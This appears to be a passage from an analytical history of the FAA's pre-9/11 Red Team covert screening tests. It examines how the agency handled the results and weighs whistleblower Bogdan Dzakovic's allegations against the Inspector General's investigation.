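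Sherman's work may not have been fully independent of the Red Team. The newspaper reported that Dzakovic and Elson had been taking their case to one television station after another. But Sherman made her own attempts, so viewers did not have to rely on the former agents' word.

Logan did better in the FAA's routine evaluations. The 9/11 Commission found that between September 1999 and September 2001, screeners at its main checkpoints met or exceeded the national average overall, in X-ray detection and in physical searches, and fell below it only in metal detection. These results are consistent with Sherman's, since a checkpoint could match the national average and still perform poorly. Red Team tests might have shown whether Logan's did, but the team ran none at the airport's checkpoints in those two years.

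In August 2001 a former FAA special agent emailed the agency's leaders about lax security at Logan airport. The 9/11 Commission did not name the sender or mention a reply. The most likely sender is Brian Sullivan, a former agent who warned officials about Logan, although Elson also fits the description. The attacks followed within weeks, so the FAA would have had time to add guards or tests but not to adopt new rules.

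Someone also hand-delivered a tape of Sherman's report to the office of Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts, who had been on the Senate committee that oversaw aviation. The Village Voice wrote that "there was no response," but did not say who had delivered the tape or what they had asked Kerry to do. The lack of a response is weak evidence that his office ignored the tape, since staff could have passed it to another agency without telling the sender.

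### How far the sources agree

The auditors had some ties to one another and to the Red Team. Kenneth Mead, who signed GAO's 1987 figures, was the Inspector General by the time of the access tests, and Red Team agents privately took their complaints to auditors. But the 1987 figures predate the Red Team, and the Inspector General's staff counted their own entries in 1999, so neither result depended on Dzakovic or Elson.

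Former agents, FAA inspectors and the Inspector General's staff all found serious failures, so exaggeration by the former agents cannot be the whole explanation. Their agreement is more convincing because their errors would have had different causes. Former agents might remember their most dramatic successes, while FAA inspectors were likely to make screening look better than it was. The Inspector General's staff avoided both problems by testing doors themselves and recording every attempt.

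The Inspector General's tests support Dzakovic's account of access control, but no public audit from before the attacks confirms that checkpoint screeners missed about 90 percent of hidden weapons. The 1998 joint test shows only that they missed more than half of whatever objects the two governments used. AccessWDUN's *Guns and knives got through airport checkpoints after Sept. 11, inspector says* (2002) cites a source familiar with the Inspector General's tests after September 11, who said screeners at 32 airports missed knives 70 percent of the time. The Red Team's published results do not cover knives.

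### What was public before the attacks

The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that unclassified audits and the news media had left the system's weaknesses "well advertised." GAO published its report on screeners on July 21, 2000, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), an aviation safety organization, reprinted the findings in an industry bulletin. The FAA removed the airports' names from the Inspector General's access report, but sources gave all eight to the Los Angeles Times. Congress had discussed the early results at a closed hearing in March 1999. Within weeks, Tebo and Wilson (1999), who both worked for airport associations, told readers of a trade magazine about the hearing in *Security Response*.

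After 1997, secrecy kept the most alarming numbers from the public. Newspaper readers could learn that screeners performed badly, but not how many weapons they missed. The FAA had a defensible reason to withhold the rates, because attackers can read audits too, as the 9/11 Commission's staff pointed out about al Qaeda. But the people with the power to change the system had evidence that it was failing. The FAA had its own inspectors' results, and the restricted report was written to answer a question from senators.

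At an April 2000 hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Oversight Hearing on Aviation Security* (2003), Senator John McCain warned that another major security tragedy "may be inevitable" and named Osama bin Laden as a continuing threat. He also said it was easy to grow complacent when terrorists had not carried out a deadly attack on a US airline since Pan Am 103. In a poll from the end of the 1990s, 78 percent of respondents considered poor maintenance a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism.

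The FAA had considered taking responsibility for screening away from the airlines, but it told Congress in 1999 that the aviation community had reached no consensus and that the airlines should keep it. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, who chaired the 2000 hearing, proposed more training for screeners, wider criminal background checks and discipline for employees who ignored access rules. Her Airport Security Improvement Act became law that November, but CBS News reported that most of its provisions had not taken effect by September 11.

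## What the FAA did with the findings

The FAA responded to Red Team findings but had no reliable way to check whether its responses had worked. The fullest account comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, whose investigators reviewed the team's records in 2002 and interviewed current and former FAA staff.

### From trip report to retest

After each mission, the Red Team sent a written report to Civil Aviation Security headquarters, which passed a summary to the field office that oversaw the airport. The field office could take whatever action it thought appropriate. Staff sent the reports and summaries consistently, although the team's charter did not specify what a report should contain or who should receive it. How much the summaries left out is unknown. If a summary recorded that screeners had missed a bomb but not how agents had hidden it, local inspectors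 would not have known what to change.

Headquarters also sent airlines letters of correction, written by its Air Carrier Liaisons, the officials who dealt with the airlines. The airlines replied to headquarters, and field offices typically saw neither the letters nor the replies. A local inspector might therefore know that a checkpoint had failed a covert test, but not what headquarters had told the airline to fix or what the airline had promised.

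Findings were most likely to stall at this point. Headquarters had the airline's reply on file but did not track whether the airline had fixed the problem. The field office had inspectors at the airport who could have checked, but they did not know what to look for.

The Inspector General's office believed that tracking would have led to consistently better screening. This may be too optimistic, because even if tracking had shown headquarters which airlines had not improved, the FAA would still have needed a way to make them improve.

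Jane Garvey, who headed the FAA from August 1997 to August 2002, described an automated system that analyzed trends in inspection findings and helped the agency adjust training and inspection schedules (*Statement of Jane Garvey to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, 2003). Her account does not contradict the investigators, because a trend can show that screening is getting worse across the country without showing whether one airline has fixed one checkpoint. According to the Office of Special Counsel, the Transportation Security Administration later set up a system to track its covert testers' recommendations and follow up when officials did not respond in time.

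A second covert test would have been the best way to check whether a problem had been fixed, but retesting was not part of the Red Team's prescribed job. Admiral Flynn, who headed the division, Leo Boivin, who managed the team, and other former members told investigators this, and the charter supports them. Retesting fell to the field offices, whose standard tests were easier, so screeners who had missed a well-hidden bomb could pass without getting any better at finding one.

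The team returned to some airports, including San Juan, Puerto Rico, which it tested in 1998 and revisited in each of the next three years. Dzakovic said that return trips were for different kinds of test, not to see whether anyone had fixed the earlier failures. In a mission folder, investigators found a handwritten note indicating that the team had scheduled one return trip specifically as a follow-up. They did not check the purpose of the other trips because they had already concluded that follow-up was not the team's mission. There could therefore have been more retests, but the published evidence supports only one.

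During the 1998 San Juan mission, a Red Team finding reached local FAA staff quickly. Carrie Hancasky, a Red Team agent, booked a flight from Miami to Barbados, got off at the San Juan stop and did not reboard. The airline was supposed to notice and unload her checked bag. A power failure had disabled its computer system for matching bags to passengers, and the airline claimed to have matched them by hand. The team suspended testing and gave the details to the FAA's field unit in San Juan. The unit discovered that Hancasky's bag had never left Miami, but it still sent the airline a letter of correction for not following the manual procedure properly. Dzakovic later accused Boivin of keeping part of this episode out of the trip report.

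Red Team members seldom learned what followed their reports. They did not hear, for example, about the training and meetings in Germany after the Frankfurt tests. Several concluded that managers had done nothing. Poor feedback also hampered later testing, because agents can't design a test of an airline's changes without knowing what they are.

In early 2001 Lynne Osmus, the deputy head of Civil Aviation Security, began an effort to give the team more feedback, ask for its members' views and circulate its findings more widely. Garvey described what was probably part of the same effort when she testified to the 9/11 Commission on May 22, 2003 (*Hearing of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*). She said that in the summer before the attacks the division's new deputy head met the team and admitted that the agency had to do better at reporting back. Neither account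 mentions tracking repairs or retesting airports, and no published evidence shows that the effort changed what happened to any finding before September 11.

The Red Team's files are good evidence about this process, because they record what staff wrote and where they sent it. They are much weaker evidence about motive, since a manager who wanted bad results to be forgotten could leave the same files as one who never thought about follow-up. The files are evidence against the simplest version of Dzakovic's charge of deliberate suppression, because managers who wanted to hide the results would have had little reason to keep sending summaries to the field offices. But they can't rule out that someone softened a summary or gave an instruction by telephone. To look into those possibilities, investigators had to rely on interviews, including interviews with the managers Dzakovic had accused.

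### Why covert tests could not support fines

The FAA held that a fine was legally enforceable only if it was based on a standardized test whose criteria the screening contractors knew in advance, so the Red Team's findings could not support one. The argument for this position is that it is unfair for a regulator to punish a company for failing a standard the regulator kept secret. The Inspector General's office reported the FAA's position but did not say whether a court would have agreed.

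The policy gave airlines a financial reason to prepare for the easy tests. Suppose an inspector runs 100 standard tests at a checkpoint and the FAA imposes the maximum fine of $11,000 for every miss. An airline that trains its screeners to catch 95 percent of the test items instead of 90 percent would avoid $55,000 in fines. It would avoid no fines by training them to find 60 percent of well-hidden bombs instead of 10 percent, although that would protect passengers far better.

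The FAA could have reduced this problem by making its standard harder. Contractors had to know the criteria but not what each bag would look like, so the agency could have told them that inspectors would hide bombs in cluttered luggage and that screeners had to find a certain share. Garvey said that in the late 1990s the FAA did adopt some of the Red Team's methods for its ordinary inspectors, under the name "Realistic Operational Testing." These were probably the tests with realistic mock bombs that the agency regarded as training. If so, screeners faced harder tests, but airlines still paid nothing when screeners failed them.

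The Inspector General's office nevertheless listed fines, along with letters of correction, among the FAA's responses to Red Team findings, but did not explain how the agency had imposed them. A field office may have read a summary, run its own standard test and fined the airline for failing it. Or some Red Team tests may have revealed a plain breach of a rule. If an airline left a missing passenger's bag on board, for example, nobody could object that the agents had hidden something too well. The legal obstacle probably mattered most for the tests of whether screeners could find weapons and bombs.

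Even a valid fine was a weak incentive. Kenneth Mead, the Inspector General, told the 9/11 Commission that fines were "a cost of doing business," and Garvey agreed with his account. James May, president of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, thought the industry had been spending $300 million to $500 million on security before the attacks, presumably per year. If the FAA had collected the maximum fine for 1,000 missed objects in a year, the airlines would have paid $11 million, less than 4 percent of the lower figure.

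The FAA could also apply pressure without fines. Its demand for action after the access tests had led one airport to post guards at its doors. But there was no equally quick way to make thousands of poorly paid screeners better at reading X-ray images.

### The rule on screening companies

The FAA could fine an airline, but it had no direct authority over the company that employed the screeners. Mead asked the 9/11 Commission what the agency was supposed to do when screeners kept failing: "Fire them?" The certification rule that Congress ordered in 1996 would have come closer to giving the FAA that power and required more training for screeners.

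In October 2000, one of the country's largest private security companies pleaded guilty to a felony and paid more than $1 million in fines and restitution for falsifying criminal history checks and screeners' qualification records at a major airport. Mead said the case was not isolated. Certification would have given the FAA direct authority over such companies and a reason to examine their records routinely, before prosecutors became involved.

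The FAA first proposed the rule in 1997, a year after Congress ordered it. The proposal then had to pass the office of the Secretary of Transportation and the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the White House. The delay was partly due to trouble with Threat Image Projection and, according to Garvey, partly due to the rule's cost. She called the rule "extraordinarily expensive" and said the FAA had withdrawn it a couple of times to rework it because it failed the cost-benefit analysis.

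A hypothetical example shows why a security rule has trouble passing such a test. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would stop half the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself only if terrorists would otherwise succeed at least once every five years. After a decade without a hijacking or bombing of a US airliner, an analyst could hardly have defended that assumption. But if each attack would do $50 billion of damage, the rule pays for itself even if terrorists would otherwise succeed only once every 250 years.

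The result therefore depends mostly on how frequent and how bad analysts expect attacks to be. The Red Team's findings could show that screening was poor, and so that a rule could stop more attacks, but not how many people would try to carry a bomb through a checkpoint or how bad the attacks would be. Mead made a similar objection when he asked how anyone could estimate the lives that efficient screeners would save from speculative attacks. He accepted cost-benefit analysis as one tool among many but thought it sometimes played too big a role in security.

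The witnesses disagreed about when the rule was ready. Garvey said the FAA had it ready in the fall of 2000, while Mead said the agency was prepared to issue it in the week of September 10, 2001. Both may be right if the FAA finished its text in 2000 and the later reviews took most of another year. The rule was not in force on September 11, nearly five years after Congress ordered it. Much of the delay came from the procedure itself, since the FAA issued a series of rules very quickly after the attacks, when it could skip several of the usual steps.

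### The industry's part

John Lehman, a member of the commission, asked May whether the airlines had lobbied heavily in the 1990s to weaken security rules and keep down the cost of screening. May, who had joined the Air Transport Association about three and a half months earlier, said he had no personal knowledge but would not be surprised if the association had worked to make rules "as cost effective as they could be." His answer adds little to what anyone would expect of a trade association.

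May also said that in 1996 the association had recommended contractor certification to the White House commission led by Vice President Gore. If so, the airlines did not oppose the rule in principle. They could still have fought its details, since their contracts would have had to cover the extra training, but no witness at the hearing gave an example of them delaying it.

Other measures are better documented. Garvey said the FAA had tried since 1992 to strengthen background checks for people who could enter secure areas without an escort, but had not found enough support in the industry or Congress. By 2001 new employees at the 20 largest airports had to pass a criminal history check, and the FAA planned to extend the requirement to all airports by the end of 2003.

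Mead gave the example of matching bags to passengers on domestic flights. The airlines had said for years that it would be too costly and bring the system to a standstill, but by May 2003 they were doing it and the system was still working. This suggests they had exaggerated, though it is not a perfect test because fewer people were flying than before the attacks.

Senator McCain told the 9/11 Commission that Congress shared the blame. He said it had passed stricter rules after Pan Am 103 and TWA 800, but industry complaints and a lack of money had delayed many of them, some by five years. He wanted Congress to insist on its decisions even when an industry objected. McCain did not claim that faster action would have prevented the attacks, since most of those measures concerned explosives in baggage.

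### The officials' defense

Garvey rejected the idea that the FAA had wasted the Red Team's work. She said the agency had created the team to inform strategic decisions, not local enforcement, although its findings sometimes led local inspectors to follow up a problem. The head of Civil Aviation Security used them in talks with airline executives about how to correct poor performance. By her account, they also affected:

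- where the FAA placed explosives detection machines
- its priorities for security research
- the training of screeners
- the criteria for CAPPS
- the procedures for matching bags to passengers

Garvey did not tie any of these changes to a particular mission, so they are hard to verify. But if her account is right, it explains much of what the investigators found. Officials who treat a failed test as evidence for a policy decision, such as using 31 missed bombs at Frankfurt to argue for new machines, may see no need to check whether the screeners at that airport have improved.

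When the commission asked why the agency had not carried out the team's recommendations, Garvey said that it had carried out "nearly all of them." Mead then clarified that the FAA had told airlines and screening companies about the failures, but he said their responses produced no permanent improvement, because his staff could still get through security when they went back. Timothy Roemer, another commissioner, asked whether they had succeeded at the same rates as before, but Mead did not give a figure. His account and Garvey's are compatible, because an agency can adopt recommendations without screeners getting better at finding bombs.

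Roemer also asked Dzakovic which figure the FAA had used to judge an airport when its field office reported a detection rate of 90 percent and the Red Team reported 10 percent. Dzakovic knew of no method for combining the two. He said there had been a division of labor between the team and the field offices, and that managers had covered up the team's results.

Garvey also defended the agency's priorities. She said that before the attacks the country was worried about delays and congestion, and that security officials had to spend limited resources on the threats known from history and intelligence, mainly bombs and attacks overseas. In testimony to the 9/11 Commission on May 23, 2003, Secretary of Transportation Norman Mineta recalled that conditions in civil aviation "did not put terrorism high on the list of priorities" (*Hearing of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the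 United States*, second session).

The 9/11 Commission's staff similarly found that the FAA's leaders concentrated on safety, customer service, capacity and economic issues. Even so, the two main items on the agency's security agenda were the screening rule and the installation of explosives detection equipment at major airports. The FAA was still trying to improve screening, but through a process that took years.

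The agency could act much faster when it knew of a plot. In 1995, when investigators in the Philippines uncovered the plan to blow up a dozen airliners, the FAA immediately issued security directives, which were binding at once, ordering airlines in the region to take new measures. It changed the measures over the following weeks as the plotters changed their plans. Officials compared a threat with the system's known weaknesses, including test results, and issued a directive if the matter was urgent. They used ordinary rulemaking for longer-term threats. A Red Team report described a weakness but not a plot, so on its own it gave officials little reason to issue a directive.

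May offered a different defense, that the airlines had carried about nine billion passengers on 50 million flights between 1990 and the attacks "without incident." This was not quite true, since he had earlier told the commissioners that hijackers seized a US airliner in 1991. More importantly, almost none of those passengers were trying to attack an aircraft. A checkpoint that misses nine out of ten hidden bombs will have a perfect record as long as nobody brings one. Some officials nevertheless took the quiet years as proof that screening worked, and one told the 9/11 Commission that the agency thought it had won the battle against hijacking.

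The defense based on intelligence is stronger. It can explain why the FAA paid little attention to small knives or to hijackers who were willing to die, but not why the agency followed up so weakly when screeners missed bombs. The FAA considered bombs the most dangerous threat, and many of the Red Team's worst results came from tests with mock bombs. The agency was spending most of $100 million a year on explosives detection equipment and had moved its target for full deployment from 2014 to 2007. During the same years, the Red Team was testing those machines and reporting poor results, and headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems the team found.

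## The whistleblower complaint and its investigation

Dzakovic spent about three years trying to get someone in government to act on the Red Team's results before he filed a formal complaint. By his account, he began to fear a disaster after roughly two years on the team and first took his concerns to his managers.

### Warnings before the attacks

In 1998 Dzakovic sent a memo up his chain of command, addressed to the FAA Administrator, Jane Garvey. He told the Paul Revere Forum in 2002 that he had yet to receive a response. In his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he said that Garvey had never acknowledged the memo and that the Secretary of Transportation had answered it, but that there was no follow-up. The two accounts are consistent if he meant in 2002 only that Garvey had not replied. He did not quote the memo or the Secretary's answer, so it is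 unclear how specific his warning was.

Dzakovic then joined other critics of the FAA around the country, and he and Steve Elson went to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. Dzakovic said a senior official there told them that the political situation between the office and the FAA prevented it from acting, and that the official later said he could do nothing without "a dead body and a smoking gun." Elson told The Village Voice that the department's chief criminal investigator, who may have been the same official, said in a meeting that the FAA was so corrupt he did not know where to begin. Only the two former agents have described these conversations.

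The claim that the office could not act against the FAA is hard to reconcile with its record. Its staff tested airport doors in 1998 and 1999, and in March 2000 it contradicted the FAA's public statements before Congress. But those were audits of a program, while Dzakovic and Elson were accusing individual managers of misconduct, which required evidence of what they had done and why. An official willing to publish an audit could still have thought such a case hopeless.

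Dzakovic and Elson next went to GAO. Dzakovic said its staff were extremely concerned but explained that they took orders from Congress and had no authority to make the FAA act. He learned only later that GAO had been reporting the same weaknesses for years. Finally, the two men took their documents to senators and representatives on the subcommittees that oversaw aviation security, who, he said, "did nothing." Congress passed the Airport Security Improvement Act in November 2000, but the men's complaint was about what the FAA did with its own test results.

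On May 18, 1999, another FAA employee, a special agent, wrote to the Inspector General's office that Boston's Logan airport was in "a critical state of non-compliance" with federal security regulations. Brian Sullivan, the former agent who later gave his own warning about Logan, gave the letter to Dzakovic's side. Dzakovic told the commission that the office had taken no credible action on it.

### The complaint of October 2001

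The FAA grounded the Red Team within days of the attacks. In HuffPost's *Former FAA Counter-Terror Expert Refuses to See United 93* (2006), Dzakovic said the agency did this because it knew the team's information was "very damning." Grounding the team did not stop the bad test results, because the Inspector General's staff took over the testing and also reported high failure rates.

In October 2001 Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel. The Special Counsel decides whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure reveals certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, and a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If so, the head of the department concerned, rather than the Special Counsel, must investigate and report back. The employee can comment on the report. The Special Counsel then judges whether its findings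 appear reasonable and sends it to the President and Congress.

Elaine Kaplan, the Special Counsel, decided that the charges deserved an investigation and referred the case to Secretary Mineta on February 5, 2002, citing a likely abuse of authority and a danger to public safety. No one had yet investigated the charges. Mineta assigned the investigation to his Inspector General, Kenneth Mead.

Dzakovic went public later that month. CBS News reported his allegation that thousands had died needlessly because the FAA willfully failed to fix security loopholes. *Homeland fails to protect whistleblowers* (Shochat, 2003) quotes him telling USA Today that there was "not one single instance" in which anyone had acted to correct a problem. Admiral Flynn, the former head of Civil Aviation Security, disagreed, telling CNN (2002) that "there was follow up on the red team testing." Both men overstated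 their case, as Mead's investigators later found letters of correction, fines and retraining, but no lasting improvement.

Mead sent his report to Kaplan on August 16, 2002. Dzakovic objected to much of it in November, and his attorney added comments in December. Kaplan raised many of the objections with Mead's office, which answered them in writing and interviewed Dzakovic for a third time on March 6, 2003. Kaplan sent her conclusions to the President on March 18.

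### Orders not to retest

Dzakovic alleged that Flynn and Leo Boivin, the team's manager, had told agents not to return to airports that did especially badly. Both men, who had retired by the time of the investigation, adamantly denied the allegation. Mead's staff concluded that retesting was the field offices' job, so they attributed the lack of retests to how the FAA had divided the work.

Dzakovic replied that the investigators should look at which tests the team had stopped doing. The team never repeated the national checkpoint series of 1997 and 1998, and he said its work narrowed until agents tested little except CTX machines. He predicted that the team's "statistical binder" would show that managers abandoned each kind of test once failure rates were high.

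At Kaplan's request, Mead's office reviewed the binder and found no such pattern. According to the Office of Special Counsel, the investigators concluded that the team had never stopped any of its main forms of testing, despite high failure rates. The national checkpoint series had been a special assignment, and the team went on testing checkpoints under the airlines' standard security program.

This refutes the claim that managers dropped whole categories of test, but not the claim that the balance between categories shifted. A team that ran 200 checkpoint tests one year and five the next would still be testing checkpoints. The published summary gives no yearly counts, but it shows that special access control tests ended after 1997 and that the checkpoint comparison was not repeated after 1998. This is what Dzakovic complained of, but the record would look the same if those tests had been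 one-off requests. Mead's office agreed with Dzakovic that the team should have done more aggressive penetration testing.

The shift to CTX machines is also poor evidence that a manager wanted to avoid bad news. The machines were the FAA's most expensive security project and the team's results with them were bad, so a manager who wanted to spare the agency embarrassment could have chosen a safer subject.

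### San Juan, April 1998

Dzakovic's account of the San Juan mission changed. In the allegation that Kaplan referred, he said the airlines suspended many security measures when the airport was busy, and that Boivin told him not to write a report and not to go back. When Mead's investigators interviewed him, he said he had written a report but, on Boivin's orders, had left out one remark. His fellow agent, Carrie Hancasky, had approached an airline's station manager about the failed baggage test, and the manager had supposedly told her, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security."

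The investigators found the report, but it did not contain the remark. The remark would be missing if Dzakovic's account were true, but also if nobody had made it. Hancasky did not recall hearing it. She had not spoken to Boivin during the trip and could say only that Dzakovic had told her at the time that Boivin wanted no more testing.

Boivin said he did not remember the mission, but he denied that he would have had the remark left out. He said he would have told the agents to report something so serious to the local field office. Because he was describing his habits, his denial carries less weight than a memory of the conversation would. The team had also given the local FAA unit the details of the failed test, so the agents had not kept the incident to themselves.

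Kaplan asked why Boivin had stopped the tests. Mead's office answered that the team's charter required testing to stop once agents had found a serious security problem, and that Hancasky had identified herself to the station manager, as the charter also required. Dzakovic said the manager did not know that Dzakovic was also an inspector, which implies that he could have continued testing. The investigators thought any further results would have been doubtful anyway because the airport knew that the FAA was testing.

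The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General could not confirm Boivin's alleged misconduct, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. The team's later visits to San Juan are evidence against a permanent order to stay away, but the only evidence on whether Boivin told Dzakovic to omit the remark is Dzakovic's recollection and Boivin's denial. In his 2003 testimony to the 9/11 Commission, Dzakovic again said that Boivin had ordered him not to write a report on the breakdown of security at the airport, and did not mention the report he had written.

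### Advance notice of CTX tests

The investigators confirmed that in August 1999 Boivin told the Red Team to contact the Federal Security Manager, the FAA's representative at a large airport, before testing CTX machines there. Dzakovic believed the purpose was to forewarn the airlines and make the machines look better. He said he gave notice on his next two missions and both airports detected everything. He then stopped giving notice, and the results fell back to their usual level.

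Boivin said he was trying to save money. Agents had been arriving at airports to find the CTX machine out of service or no trained operator on duty, so he wanted them to ask beforehand, without revealing the exact date or time. Several team members supported his account. Mead's office considered it plausible because its own testers had often found broken machines, and because the managers who received the notice worked for the FAA and were not responsible for how well airlines operated the equipment.

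Dzakovic answered that he did not recall the team having trouble with broken machines. He added that agents who found one could have tested the airline's manual back-up system instead. Mead's office said there were no back-up systems for CTX machines at the time. Dzakovic then said agents had sometimes tested back-up systems when a machine was down, and had recorded the results as "non-tests." If he was right, the office was wrong about back-ups, but agents had also encountered broken machines, as Boivin said.

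His claim about the charter, which required unannounced tests, was better supported. Mead's office agreed that the policy broke this rule but held that Boivin, who had written the charter and managed the team, had the authority to change it. The office considered it poor practice to do so by email.

The strongest evidence against Dzakovic seemed to be the test data. Failure rates were slightly higher after August 1999 than before, whereas a scheme to improve the results should have lowered them. But Dzakovic said that most agents had ignored the instruction and that Ed Kittel, the team's acting manager, had abolished it shortly afterward. He also said that the team had meanwhile switched to objects harder to recognize.

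As a hypothetical example, suppose screeners miss 60 of 100 test objects before the policy. Afterward, agents give notice of only 10 tests in 100, and screeners catch all 10 objects. In the other 90 tests, the new objects are harder to detect, and screeners miss 70 percent, or 63. The overall failure rate rises from 60 to 63 percent, even though screeners passed every test they were warned about.

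Investigators needed to compare tests with and without notice during the same months, using the same objects. Nothing in the published findings indicates that they did. Mead's office acknowledged that agents had complied inconsistently and reasonably argued that two missions therefore could not support a firm conclusion. But the same inconsistency weakens the office's own comparison of results before and after August 1999.

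Dzakovic's two missions are weak evidence too. The investigators found that he had taken part in missions with perfect detection before the policy existed, so a perfect result did not require a warning. They also found that a mission he took part in in August 1999, immediately after the policy began, recorded a failure.

Dzakovic also claimed that Boivin's instruction covered other kinds of test, and offered a witness. The witness agreed to an anonymous telephone interview with Mead's staff but then withdrew for fear of retaliation. The testimony could have contradicted Boivin's assurance that notice applied only to CTX machines, which would have made his explanation about broken equipment much less convincing.

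### The Reno study

The last allegation concerned Threat Image Projection, the software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray displays. Tony Fainberg, who headed Civil Aviation Security's policy and planning office, ran a small study in Reno, Nevada, in November 1998 and January 1999 to test whether screeners who did well with the fictional images also did well with real objects. According to Dzakovic, who assisted, the study compared the five screeners who scored best on the software with the five who scored worst. One of the five worst was exceptionally good at finding real objects. Dzakovic said Fainberg told him to leave her out because she would spoil the result.

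Fainberg denied excluding anyone and argued that he had no motive, since one unusual screener would not have appreciably affected the conclusion. This is doubtful with only ten screeners. Suppose the top five each found eight of ten real objects, four of the bottom five found three each, and the other found nine. With her included, the bottom group averages 4.2 and the gap is 3.8. Without her, the average is 3 and the gap is 5. Excluding her would not have reversed the finding, but it would have made the software look considerably better.

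David Hobbs, the Red Team member who led the study, said that to his knowledge nobody had excluded any screener. His statement is more useful than Fainberg's because Dzakovic had not accused him of anything. The simplest check would have been to count the screeners in Fainberg's final analysis, but Mead's report does not mention such a count. The investigators found no evidence for the allegation.

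They did find a different flaw. Fainberg had taken the software scores from the screeners' employer, which had collected them well before the study, when he should have had them recorded independently at the time of the covert tests. Dzakovic was wrong to believe that this was the only evaluation of the software. The FAA's Technical Center ran a validation study in 2000, and Eric Neiderman, a research psychologist and project manager there, described the Reno work as "simply a paper study that was not definitive."

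### The Special Counsel's decision

Mead concluded that the investigation "did not disclose evidence to substantiate the specific allegations of cover-up or suppression." He found "considerable merit" in Dzakovic's other concerns and described "programmatic weaknesses" in how the FAA reported and corrected the problems the Red Team found, but he did not call the program grossly mismanaged.

Kaplan wrote that Mead's report substantiated the crux of the disclosure, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the program and so created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Her wording follows the categories in the whistleblower statute, but when she referred the case, the grounds had included "abuse of authority" instead of gross mismanagement. Her reading is reasonable, because Mead had described years of serious failures that headquarters knew about and did not track, but gross mismanagement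 was her conclusion from his findings, and he did not state it himself.

Later accounts blurred these findings. The headline of a press release from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) announced a report "confirming gross mismanagement", though the text said that Mead had not substantiated suppression. AviationPros attributed the words "grossly mismanaged" to the Inspector General. OODA Loop wrote that an agency had "upheld" the complaint, which is true of the charge that the FAA neglected the warnings but not of the charge that it hid them. Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that the phrase came from a second report, by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), after Kaplan had "flunked" the first. Kaplan's letter, however, describes one report by the Inspector General, which she found reasonable, and a separate TSA letter about corrective action.

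Kaplan gave less weight than Dzakovic did to the difference between suppression and neglect, because aviation security had suffered either way. But the difference matters a good deal in choosing a remedy. A system that tracks repairs will help an agency whose staff lose sight of bad results, but managers who want to hide those results can keep them out of the system.

Admiral James Loy, the Under Secretary of Transportation for Security, replied for the TSA. He promised immediate feedback to screeners, a database for comparing an airport's results over time, and follow-up on recommendations. He also criticized the old practice of "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon." That went further than Mead, who had found some action but no lasting effect. Kaplan accepted the TSA's measures but noted that it was unclear whether the agency had written the standard testing procedures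 Mead recommended.

Kaplan asked what the department had done about the people responsible for the mismanagement. Loy replied that the TSA had assigned none of the former Red Team members to covert testing, which removed any concern about their "continued questionable performance." Kaplan pointed out that Mead had not accused the testers of anything. His findings concerned the more senior officials who had managed the program, and Loy had neither named them nor said what had happened to them. She found this part of his reply unreasonable and left the matter to future oversight. Two months later, Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that nobody had been disciplined and that the TSA had promoted many of the same managers.

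He also criticized the new testing program. He conceded that it was good at reporting results back, but said it followed an "audit" model instead of an "adversary" model, so its tests did not resemble what terrorists would do closely enough.

### How much the investigation could settle

Dzakovic compared Mead's report to a murder inquiry that concludes the victim was murdered but finds no evidence that anyone did it. The comparison assumes that the FAA's failures were deliberate, which is the point in dispute. Neglect could also have caused them, and Mead found a good deal of it.

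His more serious objection was that the investigators came from the same office he and Elson had approached before the attacks. If they had found that managers were suppressing results in 1998, people would have asked why the office had done nothing when two team members came to it. Mead's report does not mention those meetings. But the office had criticized the FAA's security for years, and the report was damaging to the agency. There is no evidence that the conflict of interest changed the findings, but an investigator from outside the department would have been easier to trust.

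Dzakovic also said that the office had failed to interview many of his witnesses, left out what others had said against the managers, and ignored his documents. He called the report falsified. The Government Accountability Project, whose lawyers represented him, ran its own inquiry, and he submitted more than 500 pages of material, including statements from current and former FAA and TSA employees. Mead's office replied that it had considered all relevant documents, and Kaplan understood that the third interview had produced nothing that would change the office's findings. The published report names only a few witnesses and refers to others as "several Red Team members," so readers cannot tell how many of Dzakovic's witnesses the investigators questioned.

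The charges were also difficult to prove. Apart from the notice policy, which Boivin had sent by email, they concerned spoken instructions from several years earlier. The accused men denied the charges, one potential witness was too frightened to talk, and the investigators had no recording or memo to settle the dispute. "Not substantiated" therefore means that the evidence was insufficient. The finding is stronger for the retesting charge, which investigators could check against the team's records, than for the San Juan and Reno charges.

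### Reprisal

Dzakovic said the FAA removed him as a Red Team leader without explanation after he filed his complaint. The TSA then took over his division. For most of 2002 he punched holes in paper and assembled orientation binders for new employees. Tom Devine, his lawyer, told Shochat that he had also worked the overnight shift. Mead's report of August 2002 describes the job more favorably, as temporary duties "assisting in the orientation" of the TSA's new airport security directors.

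The TSA gave Dzakovic another post in late January 2003, around the time Kaplan asked about his employment. Loy said the post would use Dzakovic's skill at assessing threats and working in a crisis. Dzakovic called it make-work. In 2006 he told USA Today, in the article AviationPros reprinted, that he was earning about $110,000 a year for tasks such as updating agency phone books. A TSA spokesman would not discuss the allegation of reprisal but said Dzakovic had found "a productive position."

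The TSA excluded every former member of the team from covert testing, so his exclusion does not show that the agency singled him out. The clerical work is better evidence of reprisal, because an agency urgently building a new security system had obvious uses for someone with 14 years' experience. The best test would be to compare his duties with those of colleagues who had not complained, but no such comparison is public.

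Dzakovic said the TSA had treated Hancasky in a similar way, and called it "the most repulsive thing" he had seen the bureaucrats do. He is the only public source for this claim. Hancasky was among the current and former employees who contributed to his rebuttal of Mead's report, and she had not asked for anonymity. Her earlier testimony had partly helped the managers, because it did not support Dzakovic's account of the station manager's remark.

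The witness who withdrew had reason to be cautious. Federal law had prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers since 1978, but Shochat reported that a 1999 appeals court decision, *White v. Lachance*, had set such a high standard of proof that employees rarely won. Agencies could also revoke a whistleblower's security clearance without facing an appeal under the whistleblower law.

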